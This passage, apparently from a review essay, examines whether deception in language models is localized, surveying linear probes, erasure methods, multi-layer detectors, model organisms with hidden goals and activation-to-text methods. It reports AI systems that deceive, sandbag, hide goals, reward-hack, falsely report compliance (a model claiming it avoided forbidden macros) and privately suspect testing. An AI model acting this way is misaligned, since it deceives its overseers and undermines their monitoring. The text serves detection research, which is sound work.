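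Several of these accounts could be true of the same model, and some results would fit more than one of them. If a detector missed a new kind of lie, for instance, the model might have produced that lie through a different mechanism or through general problem-solving, or the detector might have been a bad one.

### What it would take to show a mechanism

Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, describe two strategies that biologists use to explain complex systems. Decomposition divides what the system does into smaller tasks, and localization identifies the parts that carry out those tasks. Both strategies assume that the system is nearly decomposable, which may be false. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some explanations in neuroscience already use neither strategy.

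The simplest hypothesis is that one part is responsible for a whole ability, as Broca proposed for articulate speech. A claim to have found "the deception direction" would be an example. Petri Ylikoski points out in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that even if such a claim is correct, it identifies what produces the effect but doesn't explain how. Researchers can learn more if the claim fails, because they then know they need to divide the task further or differently, as Wernicke did with language. The parts can be scattered across the system and serve other functions too, but researchers must be able to understand what each one does on its own.

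The obvious way to divide a task into steps may not match the parts of the system that performs it. Bechtel discusses James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine at a steady speed. A programmer might divide this job into measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed and adjusting the valve. In Watt's device, two arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. The device has distinct parts with distinct jobs, but no part makes the comparison. Researchers who divide deception into recalling the truth, modelling the listener and choosing a falsehood could similarly be looking for steps that a network does not take.

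In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticise many studies of AI models for stopping once they have located a component that affects the behaviour being studied. They argue that an explanation should define the task, list the steps that perform it and say which components carry out each step. To recall the capital of France, for example, a model might raise the scores of words associated with France and of words associated with capitals, add each word's scores together and choose the word with the highest total.

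Vilas and colleagues also call for severe tests, which a proposed mechanism would probably fail if it did not exist. Anthropic's researchers ran some useful checks of this kind. Their method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training, as it should. Most of the 1,000 random directions they tried in a sleeper agent did poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 0.953. A high score in that model was therefore weak evidence that a direction was related to deception.

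Hu and colleagues separate the claims that researchers tend to run together. Applied to a signal that accompanies lying, their distinctions look like this:

| Claim about the signal | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The information is present | A probe reads it correctly on new examples |
| The model uses it | Changing the signal changes whether the model lies |
| It has a particular role | Changing it has the effects that one account predicts and rival accounts do not |
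| It belongs to an organized mechanism | Blocking a connection between two parts changes the second part as predicted |
| The mechanism is general | The same account holds for other lies, training runs and models |

Suppose a model stops lying when researchers suppress a direction in its activations. Its lying must have depended on something they changed, but the direction could represent what is true, what the user believes or the instruction to lie. If it represents what is true, suppressing it should also make the model worse at answering plain factual questions. If it represents the instruction, the model might also stop following harmless instructions.

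Hu and colleagues caution that what researchers find depends partly on how they measure it, and that the choice to look for a neuron, a direction or a circuit is itself a hypothesis to test. They also cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carry it out. A mechanism for deception could therefore be localized in every model but in a different place in each.

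By these standards, Anthropic showed that its sleeper agents contained information about their coming misbehaviour. It did not report changing that information to see whether the misbehaviour would stop.

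## One deception direction or many

A linear probe trained on one kind of deception should also detect other kinds if a model's activations shift along the same direction whenever it deceives, but should fail on them if each kind has its own direction. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2023, and some probes have detected kinds of deception they were not trained on while others have not.

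### Training a probe on contrasting prompts

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for training a deception probe. Researchers take short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", and insert each one twice as the model's own response. The system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a dishonest person in the other. The researchers record the activations at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens of the response. The recording stops at about "The blue whale is the", before the text reveals whether the statement is true, so the probe has to rely on what the instruction changed inside the model.

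The probe gives each activation *h* a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is the probe's direction and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression chooses *w* and *b* to minimize the average of

log(1 + e<sup>−*ys*</sup>)

where *y* is +1 for the dishonest prompt and −1 for the honest one. For example, a score of 2 costs 0.13 if the prompt was dishonest and 2.13 if it was honest, so training pushes the scores of the two groups apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues fit a probe of this kind at each of six layers, and also train larger detectors.

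The probe's success on new examples of the same kind shows only that the two instructions leave different traces. Changing the subject matter does not make the test much harder. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on a small model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored a perfect 1.0 on the other two. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, which the probes may have learned to recognize. A direction that still detects lies told for a different reason and in a different format is better evidence of something common to deception.

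### From false statements to strategic deception

The first probes of this kind were built to detect truth rather than deception. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction could do this. A year later, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of statements from their own training data. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained failures like this with two directions, one for truth and one for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, which a probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes together. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reviews work from 2024 in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 datasets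 largely solved the problem.

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, studied models that deceive in pursuit of a goal. The researchers trained a probe on simple factual statements with honest and dishonest prompts, then tested it on responses that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself. In some tests the model concealed insider trading, and in others it sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROCs on such tests were above 0.96, a strong result for a probe trained only on simple facts.

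However, the probe fired far less on responses to ordinary requests than on text from scenarios involving deception. Apollo Research concluded that it may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. For instance, it fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. A second probe, trained on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie, could separate deceptive responses from honest ones within the scenarios, but not from ordinary responses. The two probes evidently found different directions. Another model, GPT-4o, did about as well as the best probes just by reading the transcripts, so these tests did not require information beyond the transcripts.

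*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) provides the best evidence for one broad direction. Language models played a game in which two "impostors" secretly kill the five other players and try not to be voted out. The models received the rules but no suggestions about how to deceive. In Microsoft's Phi-4, a probe trained on contrasting prompts like Apollo's reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception during the game, and probes worked at most layers. But the "deceptive" label coincided closely with being an impostor, and the prompt told each player its role. The results would therefore also fit a probe that detected only the role. Such a probe would score very well on deception and somewhat worse on lying, because impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust.

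### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether one probe could detect many kinds of deception, using ten datasets of responses from Google's Gemma 2 9B. The default probe, which used the same "honest person" and "dishonest person" prompts as Apollo's probe, had an average AUROC of only 0.689.

The researchers then wrote new pairs of prompts. Sixteen pairs targeted types of deception from a published taxonomy, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. The pair for white lies told the model either to answer truthfully even if the truth was mildly negative, or to spare the listener's feelings. Other pairs varied only the wording of the instruction to be honest or dishonest. The best single probe, chosen on a small set of examples kept out of the test, averaged 0.721 across the datasets. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

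| Dataset | Default probe | Best type-specific probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The default probe's 0.374 on the last dataset is worse than guessing, because it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one scenario it misjudged, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

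The average of 0.797 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each dataset's winner after seeing the scores. To check how much of the advantage was luck, they split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. They also generated new examples of each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with 3 expected by chance. Matching a probe to a type of deception therefore helps, but not reliably.

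The 16 types of deception seem to correspond to a handful of overlapping directions rather than 16 separate signals. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.85. The probes for bluffing, concealment and overt lies belonged to a looser group, and the probe for counterfeit evidence resembled none of the others.

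Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The information is therefore in the activations, and the default probe fails because it uses the wrong direction. But a probe trained on one dataset can use any difference between that dataset's honest and dishonest examples. In one dataset the model was instructed to deceive, and another had only 54 examples.

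### What the choice of layer says about place

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompt, training facts, tokens and layer, and calculated how much of the variation in performance each choice explained. The prompt explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7% and the training facts 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

The researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, so their result doesn't establish that deception has no particular place in the sequence of layers. A signal that first appears at layer 18 may remain in the residual stream and still be readable at all three. The result shows that the signal persists through part of the network, but it is little evidence of where the signal originates. The prompt had a large effect, which means that different prompts lead to different directions within the same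 layer.

Depth matters more in studies that include early layers. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that probes were close to chance in early layers, did best about two-thirds of the way through the model, and then declined slightly. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared layers one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through a Mistral model, and the better layer depended on the task. Using the deeper layer raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on a game of convincing the user, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 when the model gave wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful.

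A probe that succeeds on a model's lies may be detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than the truth. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements either correctly or incorrectly, and could predict the model's "True" or "False" answer from the middle layers in both cases. They infer that the model keeps the facts intact and reverses the answer late in the network. But when a model lies consistently, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained only on those lies could be detecting either one. The result therefore does not show where the reversal takes place.

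### When a probe fails on a new kind of lie

When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, a common direction may still exist that training did not find, so the failure is weaker evidence for separate signals than it seems. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe scored 0.874 on insider trading when the model had to confirm its lie and 0.706 when the model wrote a report, and it scored 0.606 on sandbagging. They then calculated the role-play data's principal components, the directions along which its activations varied most, and searched the top 100 for a subset that would transfer better. A probe still trained only on role-play reached 0.929 on the insider trading report with about 15 components and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14.

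The role-play data therefore contained directions that worked elsewhere, but the ordinary probe had given too much weight to features specific to role-play. The researchers needed labelled examples of each new type of deception to find the best components, which differed from test to test. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without seeing the new data, the score on sandbagging rose only to 0.662.

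Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general and domain-specific directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on most other kinds. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, including sycophantic lies. After removing the directions that worked across domains, the researchers still found others that worked in one domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

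The joint probe could succeed even if the different kinds of lie shared no signal. Suppose that flattering lies shift neuron 1 by 3.2 standard deviations, lies about a crime shift neuron 2 by the same amount, and the noise in the two neurons is independent. A probe that reads only neuron 1 scores 0.99 on flattery and 0.50 on crime, while a probe that adds the two neurons scores 0.95 on both. With ten unrelated kinds of lie and ten neurons, the sum would score only 0.76, so a high joint score across many domains is some evidence of sharing. But the sum would still do well if each separate signal were strong enough. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

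Training can also change how closely the signals align. Probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before Llama-3.3-70B was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. Findings about deception directions in one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

The most puzzling failures are scores far below 0.5. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on cases where a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, and most scored between 0.12 and 0.19. An unrelated direction would score about 0.5, so these probes must have been detecting something that was reliably reversed in these cases. The false denials probably resemble a well-behaved model's refusals, while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge. A probe that partly detects misbehavior would then rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the false denials.

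### Counting directions by removing them

Another approach is to find a deception direction, delete it and see whether another remains. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this method, called iterative null-space projection, to remove information about gender from numerical representations of words. Applied to deception, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate deceptive from honest activations, and scale its direction *w* to length one.
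2. Replace every activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*, which deletes that direction.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Continue until a new classifier does no better than chance, then count the deleted directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed linear directions that encoded gender over 35 rounds, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. They described gender as occupying "dozens to hundreds" of directions at right angles to one another. A small non-linear network could still recover gender 85% of the time, so removing the linear directions did not remove all the information.

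Boxo and colleagues applied the method to deception in six models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). They asked each model to argue for either the right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and probed the last token of the argument. The probes were close to chance on the smallest models, 70% to 80% accurate on models with 7 billion parameters or more, and over 90% accurate on larger models trained to reason. Removing about 20 directions brought the probe down to chance in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it took nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

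These numbers could mean that larger models have many mechanisms for deception, or that they store the same information many times. The numbers could also be an artifact of the method.

### Why the count can mislead

The count does not measure how widely a signal is spread across neurons. In the 4,096-neuron example, the method would ideally stop after one round, even though every neuron carried the signal.

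The erasure count also does not measure the number of underlying signals. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the count can change from one to two when the same information is stored in different coordinates. In a simple example based on the proof, neuron 1 holds *S* + *N* and neuron 2 holds *N*, where *S* is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest statement, and *N* is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1.

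The best probe subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, which cancels the noise and gives *S* exactly. Deleting that direction leaves only the sum of the two neurons, *S* + 2*N*. This still contains *S*, so a second probe scores 0.76, and the method counts two directions. The method would have counted only one direction for the same lie if the network had stored *S* in one neuron and *N* in the other.

Deleting neuron 1 in the first network would have removed the whole signal at once, because neuron 2 contains only noise. Neuron 1 is the direction between the average lie and the average honest statement. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) deleted this kind of direction from the gender data, and one deletion achieved what took the iterative method 10 to 15 rounds. Deleting random directions afterwards reproduced the iterative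 method's other effects on the word representations, which suggests that many of its later rounds did little that was specific to gender.

With a two-way label such as "deceptive" or "honest", deleting a single direction can always make the two groups' average activations equal, and logistic regression can then do no better than a constant guess. This is true even if several mechanisms produce the deception, because their effects add up to one average difference. So the number of directions deleted, whether one or 100, doesn't show how many mechanisms there are.

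Having few examples makes the problem worse. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on the method, warned that probes can overfit when there are too many features. Jin and colleagues measured a related effect with artificial data in 1,024 dimensions, only one of which determined the label. They estimated the difference between the two averages, deleted it, and trained a new probe on fresh data. The new probe still scored 0.881 when the estimate came from 100 examples, compared with 0.572 when it came from 8,000.

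Each of the 1,023 irrelevant dimensions adds a small random error to the estimate. The true difference between the averages is about 1.6, but with 100 examples the combined error has a length of about 6.4. The estimated direction therefore has a cosine of only about 0.24 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect alignment. With 8,000 examples, the cosine is about 0.91. A researcher with 100 examples would have to delete multiple estimated directions to remove the signal, even though it occupies only one.

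Boxo and colleagues' models have thousands of dimensions, and they used 400 arguments per model to check whether the models followed instructions. If the probes were trained on a similar number, many of the directions they counted could come from estimation error. This error would increase with layer width, which might help explain why the count was higher in larger models. All the arguments also involved the same kind of deception, so even if the directions are real, they cannot correspond to different kinds of lie. The type-specific probes of Natarajan and colleagues and the domain-specific directions of Ying and colleagues are better evidence that deception has more than one signal. The directions Boxo and colleagues found could still be redundant copies of one signal, but a probe cannot confirm that the model uses more than one of them.

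## Detectors that read more than a single direction

A detector can combine signals from several layers and tokens instead of reading one direction at one layer. This could help if different kinds of lie leave different traces. Haxby and colleagues similarly used a pattern across a wide stretch of cortex to identify what people were looking at. Several groups tested both kinds of detector in 2026, and the results depended partly on whether a prompt had told the model to lie or training had given it something to hide.

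### Lies that come from training

To study the second kind of lie, researchers use model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal. But a model trained to deny a goal may have learned only to produce the denial, without representing it as false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms for the UK government's AI Security Institute and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. Llama-3.3-70B, the starting point for many of them, was also unreliable when asked about itself. Without any special training, it confessed to hidden goals and similar misconduct on 17% to 27% of questions.

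The researchers therefore trained their own 13 organisms, of seven types, from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. One type assumes that every user is a woman, another fabricates citations about AI safety, and a third deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. Each organism admits its behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when a user asks. For example, when a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the first type used the feminine "allée". When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

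Training also covered the written reasoning, so the admissions could have been a memorized script. To check, the researchers set new tasks that involved the hidden belief only indirectly. The gender organisms behaved as intended in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems. These results are reasonable evidence that the beliefs go beyond a script, but they don't prove that the belief is active during every denial.

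Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that do not read the written reasoning. The table gives each one's median AUROC and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears as honest. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
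| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo's probe | One layer, averaged over the answer | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did-You-Lie" probe | One layer, at the model's yes or no when asked if it lied | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model given the whole transcript including the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

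All four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. More capable models may represent their own dishonesty more clearly. But the judge, which reads no activations, also improved, so part of the trend may come from what the models write.

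The sharp drop on trained lies looks worse in balanced accuracy than in AUROC because the researchers set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 means the curves' centers are about 0.95 standard deviations apart. A threshold that only 1% of honest answers exceed would then catch 8.5% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54, while a threshold halfway between the centers would give 0.68. Apollo's probe, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52, could therefore have been detecting a real but weak signal.

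The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a system prompt to produce the gender organisms' behaviour in an ordinary model, Apollo's probe still did little better than chance, so it probably cannot detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that it failed on the organisms because the behaviour had been trained into them. Each probe reads only one layer, and Cooney and colleagues proposed multi-layer probes as a possible remedy.

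### Reading six layers at once

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, published detectors of this kind in October 2026. They trained the detectors on Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. Whether "Yes" is a lie depends on whether the earlier answer was honest, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognizing the reply. In nearly all the training data, a reader can tell which statements are false from the transcript or common knowledge.

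The researchers compared four designs, all of which read six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model:

| Design | How it works | Hidden-goal denials, median AUROC | Kimi K3's hidden side tasks, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Fits a linear probe to each layer at the last token, then averages the scores | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | Does the same with a two-layer network in place of each linear probe | 0.89 | 0.94 |
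| Covariance | Joins the six layers at each token and scores both their average and how their values vary together | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Axial | Uses attention to combine information across tokens, then across layers | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The covariance and axial designs read every token of the last exchange. The axial design has 7.6 million trainable parameters for the Qwen organisms, about 250 times as many as the linear design.

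For the hidden-goal test, the researchers used seven of the organisms from *Did you lie?* and one of their own. They asked each organism about its own goal, where a denial would be a lie, and about goals it did not have, where a denial would be honest. They then removed the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" before applying the probes.

The four designs nearly tied on this test, and none was best on every organism. On the organism that assumes users are women, the linear design scored 0.90 and the axial probe 0.81, but on the one that assumes they are men, they scored 0.76 and 0.83. Reading more tokens, or combining the layers in a more complicated way, added almost nothing here. The tie does not show that one layer is enough, because the linear design also reads six.

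The last column of the table comes from the tests of AI agents with hidden side tasks. Detectors that read more widely did better on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, but on the other large models the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another. The amount of training data could matter more than the design. Increasing the training set from about 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the small neural network's AUROC on Kimi K3 by 0.175. The agents were following instructions, and the probes read their activations after the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" These scores may therefore reflect departures from the user's request more than lying.

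The agent tests also give some evidence that different falsehoods share a signal. Training on about 6,000 transcripts from several sources, instead of the same number from one, improved the AUROC by less than 0.05 wherever the researchers found a clear gain. Such small gains would be surprising if each kind of falsehood had its own signal. But 19 of the 28 sources end with the same sort of follow-up question, so they are less varied than one might expect.

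### The same denial from two models

The study tested the axial probe on two models that give the same denial of a hidden goal, though only one of them has it. The goal is to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. The probe separated the lying denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

This comparison leaves open whether the probe detected lying or some other difference between the two models. The Bird Labs organism allows a stricter test because it pursues its goal only if the system prompt labels the user an enterprise customer. With a free-tier user, it doesn't have this goal but gives the same denial. At a threshold that caught 94% of the enterprise lies, the probe flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials. It still tended to score these denials higher than honest answers about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. A probe that detected only lying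 would have an AUROC near 0.5. The probe may partly respond to the topic, or the model may keep some trace of the goal even with free-tier users.

Outside these planted cases, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions that the same model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes falsely. All four designs reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the researchers used only the clearest answers and left out the other 81% to 92%. Another model also labelled the answers by judging whether each was false, which does not establish what the answering model believed.

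A much simpler detector matched the axial probe on the hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.91. It reads no activations. Instead, it asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities the model gives to "no" and "yes". In these model organisms, the output probabilities evidently carried information that a denial was false.

### Why the two studies disagree

On the seven organisms that both studies tested, the Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the axial probe 0.94. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to explain the gap by testing linear probes that read one layer at the last token of the denial. Their medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deepest of the six layers. The detector's design therefore accounts for between about half of the gap and all of it, depending on which layer the linear probe reads. Any remainder could come from the training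 data, the questions or the token each probe read.

Reading more widely made a big difference in this comparison, but the four designs nearly tied in the earlier test. That may be because the linear design in the earlier test averaged six layers instead of relying on one, and because the researchers had asked the model whether it responded truthfully. Answering that question may lead the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, where even a simple probe can read it.

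The axial probe also had help when it scored 0.94, because the transcript still included the model's written reasoning, which stated the hidden goal. Without the reasoning, and with the follow-up question added, the probe averaged about 0.82 on the two gender organisms, close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.83. It still averaged about 0.92 on the four organisms adapted from AuditBench, an existing set of models with hidden behaviours, compared with 0.74 for the Did-You-Lie probe, so its advantage on those organisms is more convincing.

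Neither study solved the case of the organism that does badly at maths on purpose. The axial probe scored only 0.63 on its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model does not always believe it has this goal, partly because it tends to write "I am trained to" underperform in its reasoning, whereas other organisms state what they know or do. The score rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the organism's answer to a maths question earlier in the conversation. The example may have reminded the model of its goal, or the score may have risen because the conversation now contained evidence against the denial, as in most of the probe's training data.

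Testing these detectors involves a circularity that a better detector will not remove. To label a denial as a lie, researchers must first establish what the model believes, which Cooney and colleagues point out is itself a form of lie detection. Any test set will therefore contain only lies that at least one method can already detect.

### A contest with and without internal access

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect lies by models from three families. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller language model as a judge. In the other, they could also read the suspect's activations and output probabilities. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led for most of the month and finished with an average AUROC of 0.926 without internal access and 0.945 with it. Another team overtook it on the last day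 with about 0.95 and 0.97.

The gap of 0.019 is only weak evidence about activations, because EleutherAI used nearly the same method in both tracks. Its judge first answered the user's question itself, then broke the suspect's reply into claims and decided whether any of them were deceptive. The version with internal access also showed the suspect its own conversation, asked whether the reply was honest and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". It used a linear probe only when the transcript involved tools and the judge had found no claims it could check.

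EleutherAI had good reason not to rely on probes. One of the organizers' probes scored 0.989 on the Qwen models in one dataset and 0.480 on the same model family in the other. After the contest, the team tested five linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but reversed on at least one, giving honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The team now suggests running several narrow probes together, including some for properties other than lying, such as whether a reply is inaccurate or whether the model changed its answer partway through.

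The judge's success also did not come entirely from reading the suspect's words. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then gave all 120 the same reply: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie only for the first 60. Three judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76, and checking only whether a judge could answer the question itself scored about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the questions one can answer are a good guide to the questions another can answer. A high score on lies about general knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found anything specific to the suspect. The Bird Labs denials are better evidence, because general knowledge doesn't help a judge tell which model has the goal.

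### Translating an activation into words

All of these detectors look for a property that someone chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that turns an activation into a short written description. It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes the description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor succeed.

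The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss a substantial part of the activation.

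The two models could have invented a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries of text. Reconstruction got only slightly worse when the researchers later paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used the method to audit its Claude models before release. In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The model gave no reason in its visible output, but the method's descriptions referred to misleading whatever would grade the task.

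Another case involved a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

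The descriptions also sometimes included a suspicion by Opus 4.6 that it was being tested. This happened in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated the suspicion in its text. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Making test questions more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, as expected if the method detects real suspicion. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own text, so the rates are useful mainly for comparison.

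The method's best evidence about location came from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Automated investigators with access to the descriptions could identify the objective without seeing the training data. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network included the general idea of exploiting reward models. Those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular flaws but not the general idea, so an auditor who read only the later layer could have missed the objective.

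The verbalizer's fluent descriptions often include invented details, such as a quotation that does not appear in the text. Their broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it may also infer things the activation doesn't contain. In the hidden-objective audit, it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some information about the objective. The difference between layers is some evidence that it was also reading the activations.

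### Whether the model uses what a detector reads

A signal used to detect cheating may represent the idea of gaming a test, whether or not the model is acting on it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a direction in a model's activations associated with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Its probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed, so the signal is useful. But one of the internet passages that activated the direction most strongly was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests.

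Detectors that use a follow-up question are also limited because the signal they read at the model's reply comes after the lie and so cannot have caused it. The model might compute that its answer was false only when asked about it. This matters little for catching the lie, but the signal would mislead someone looking for the mechanism that produced it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested in a simple case whether a model used the information they had read from its activations. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token, used the reconstructor to turn the change into a direction, and added it to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, so its belief about the reward affected its choice. The behaviour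 was fragile, and they could not reproduce the set-up reliably through Anthropic's public service.

Even if a detector reads six layers, those layers may not all help produce the lie, because a signal from a single early component can persist in the residual stream. Researchers could test for this by disabling that component, then checking whether the signal disappears from the later layers and whether the model still lies.

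## What happens when parts are removed or swapped

Removing part of a model is the most direct way to test whether the model depends on it, but researchers can misread the result, as Jackson warned about brain damage. Modern animal experiments show that a lesion can make a dispensable part of the brain look essential or an important part look useless.

### What a lesion can prove

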